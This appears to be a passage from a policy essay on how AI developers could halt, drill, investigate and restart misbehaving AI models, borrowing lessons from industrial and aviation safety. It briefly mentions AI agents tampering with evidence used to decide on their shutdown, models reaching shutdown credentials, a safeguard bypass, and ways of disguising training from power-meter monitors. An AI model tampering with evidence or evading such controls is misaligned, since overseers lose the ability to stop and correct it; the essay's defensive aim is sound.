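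US rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators and require plants to maintain the shutdown equipment. California's refinery standard also lets any employee recommend a shutdown and lets the operator in charge of the unit order one. An AI developer could easily adopt the same rule. The engineer who notices strange behavior may be junior, and shouldn't have to find a senior manager at night before anyone can act.

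Alarms don't help if people misread them. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators saw high-pressure alarms but blamed a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers. OpenAI's staff made a similar but less serious mistake when they decided they didn't need to stop the run flagged on June 27.

The shutdown system can also be a target. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI developer should therefore keep its shutdown tools and their credentials on systems that its models can't reach.

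Plants test their shutdown equipment regularly because a fault in it may have no visible effect until someone needs it. If such faults appear at a rate of λ per year, and a test every T years finds and fixes them, the average chance that the stop is broken when needed is roughly

λT / 2

This works when λT is small. With one hidden fault every ten years on average, yearly tests leave a 5 percent chance that the stop fails when needed, and monthly tests about 0.4 percent. At the same fault rate, after seven years without a test, as with the missing counter at Knight Capital, the chance that the stop no longer works would be about 50 percent. Software usually breaks when somebody changes it rather than when it gets old, so an AI developer should also test the stop after every major change to its serving system.

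Industrial plants can't stop production for every test, so engineers close some valves partway to confirm that they still move. An AI operator could similarly test its halt one region at a time, though this wouldn't reveal problems that occur only when every region stops together.

### Rehearsing a halt

Technology companies already rehearse large failures. Google runs exercises in which staff deliberately disable systems, and Netflix practices moving its users out of an entire AWS region. These exercises succeed if customers notice nothing. A halt drill is meant to stop a model everywhere it runs, and a company that is very good at surviving outages may still be bad at that.

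A company could rehearse a full halt safely with a small, harmless model deployed in the same regions and partner clouds as its main product. Staff would issue the order without warning and measure the time until the last copy stopped. To test the inventory, a separate team could start 20 unlisted copies beforehand. If responders found 17, they would have found 85 percent of the planted copies. Finding all 20 would not prove that the search was complete, because a search with an 86 percent chance of finding each copy would still find all 20 about 5 percent of the time.

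The drill should use the people who would act in a real emergency. Each control needs a named person with authority to use it, a deputy for when that person is asleep or traveling, and a phone number that works when the company's own network is down. Partner cloud providers and data center operators need to take part too, since a developer can't test their response alone.

McEachran also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. Those standards could reasonably specify how often companies should hold such drills.

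### Keeping the evidence

Investigators will want the logs, the agents' messages, the list of credentials and the weights. They may also want the contents of the chips' memory, which disappear when the power goes off. Copying the full memory of one Kimi K3 instance on 32 H100s, about 2,560 gigabytes, takes 34 minutes at ten gigabits per second. Waiting to copy every instance could delay the halt for hours. A sensible compromise is to disconnect one or two instances from the network, preserve them, and end the rest immediately.

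Responders should copy the logs to storage that the model's agents have never been able to reach. Perez points out that a system may tamper with the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. People will later need the same evidence to decide whether to restart it.

### Restarting in stages

A halted system can become dangerous again if someone changes it without knowing what keeps it halted. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held by a combination of hand brakes and air brakes. A locomotive caught fire that night. Firefighters shut down its engine, following the railway's instructions, which left nothing to maintain the air pressure. The brakes slowly lost their grip, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. An engineer who restores a failed network or an old configuration could similarly undo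 the halt of an AI model without realizing it. Everyone who can change those systems needs to know that the halt is deliberate and who may end it.

Before restarting the model, the operator also has to deal with any tasks still in a queue and any instructions the model has already sent that may still take effect. If staff restore the queue along with the model, its agents could resume the work that led to the halt.

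Aviation has clearer rules for returning a fleet to service. US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 without setting a return date. By the time they lifted the order in November 2020, they had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. They also grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 over battery fires, and let each aircraft return once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. OpenAI, by contrast, resumed its tests in July 2026 before it understood what its agents had been doing.

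Before restarting an AI model, the operator could be required to find and fix the problem that led to the halt, and to have an independent evaluator test the fix. The model could then return to a small group of users, at first without tools or internet access, and regain these gradually if nothing went wrong. Anthropic brought back Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in stages, after training a filter to block the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. The operator should also have to show before each stage that its shutdown command works, since the first attempt to halt the model may have exposed faults in the command.

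A regulator might allow a site to resume inference but not training, and an outside power meter could help enforce this. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising training and found that even the most effective one escaped detection over a full day in at most 13 percent of runs. That disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing power for the same result in small-scale tests. But the power data came from simulations, and other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms. Inspectors would therefore still need a way to check what the site was running.
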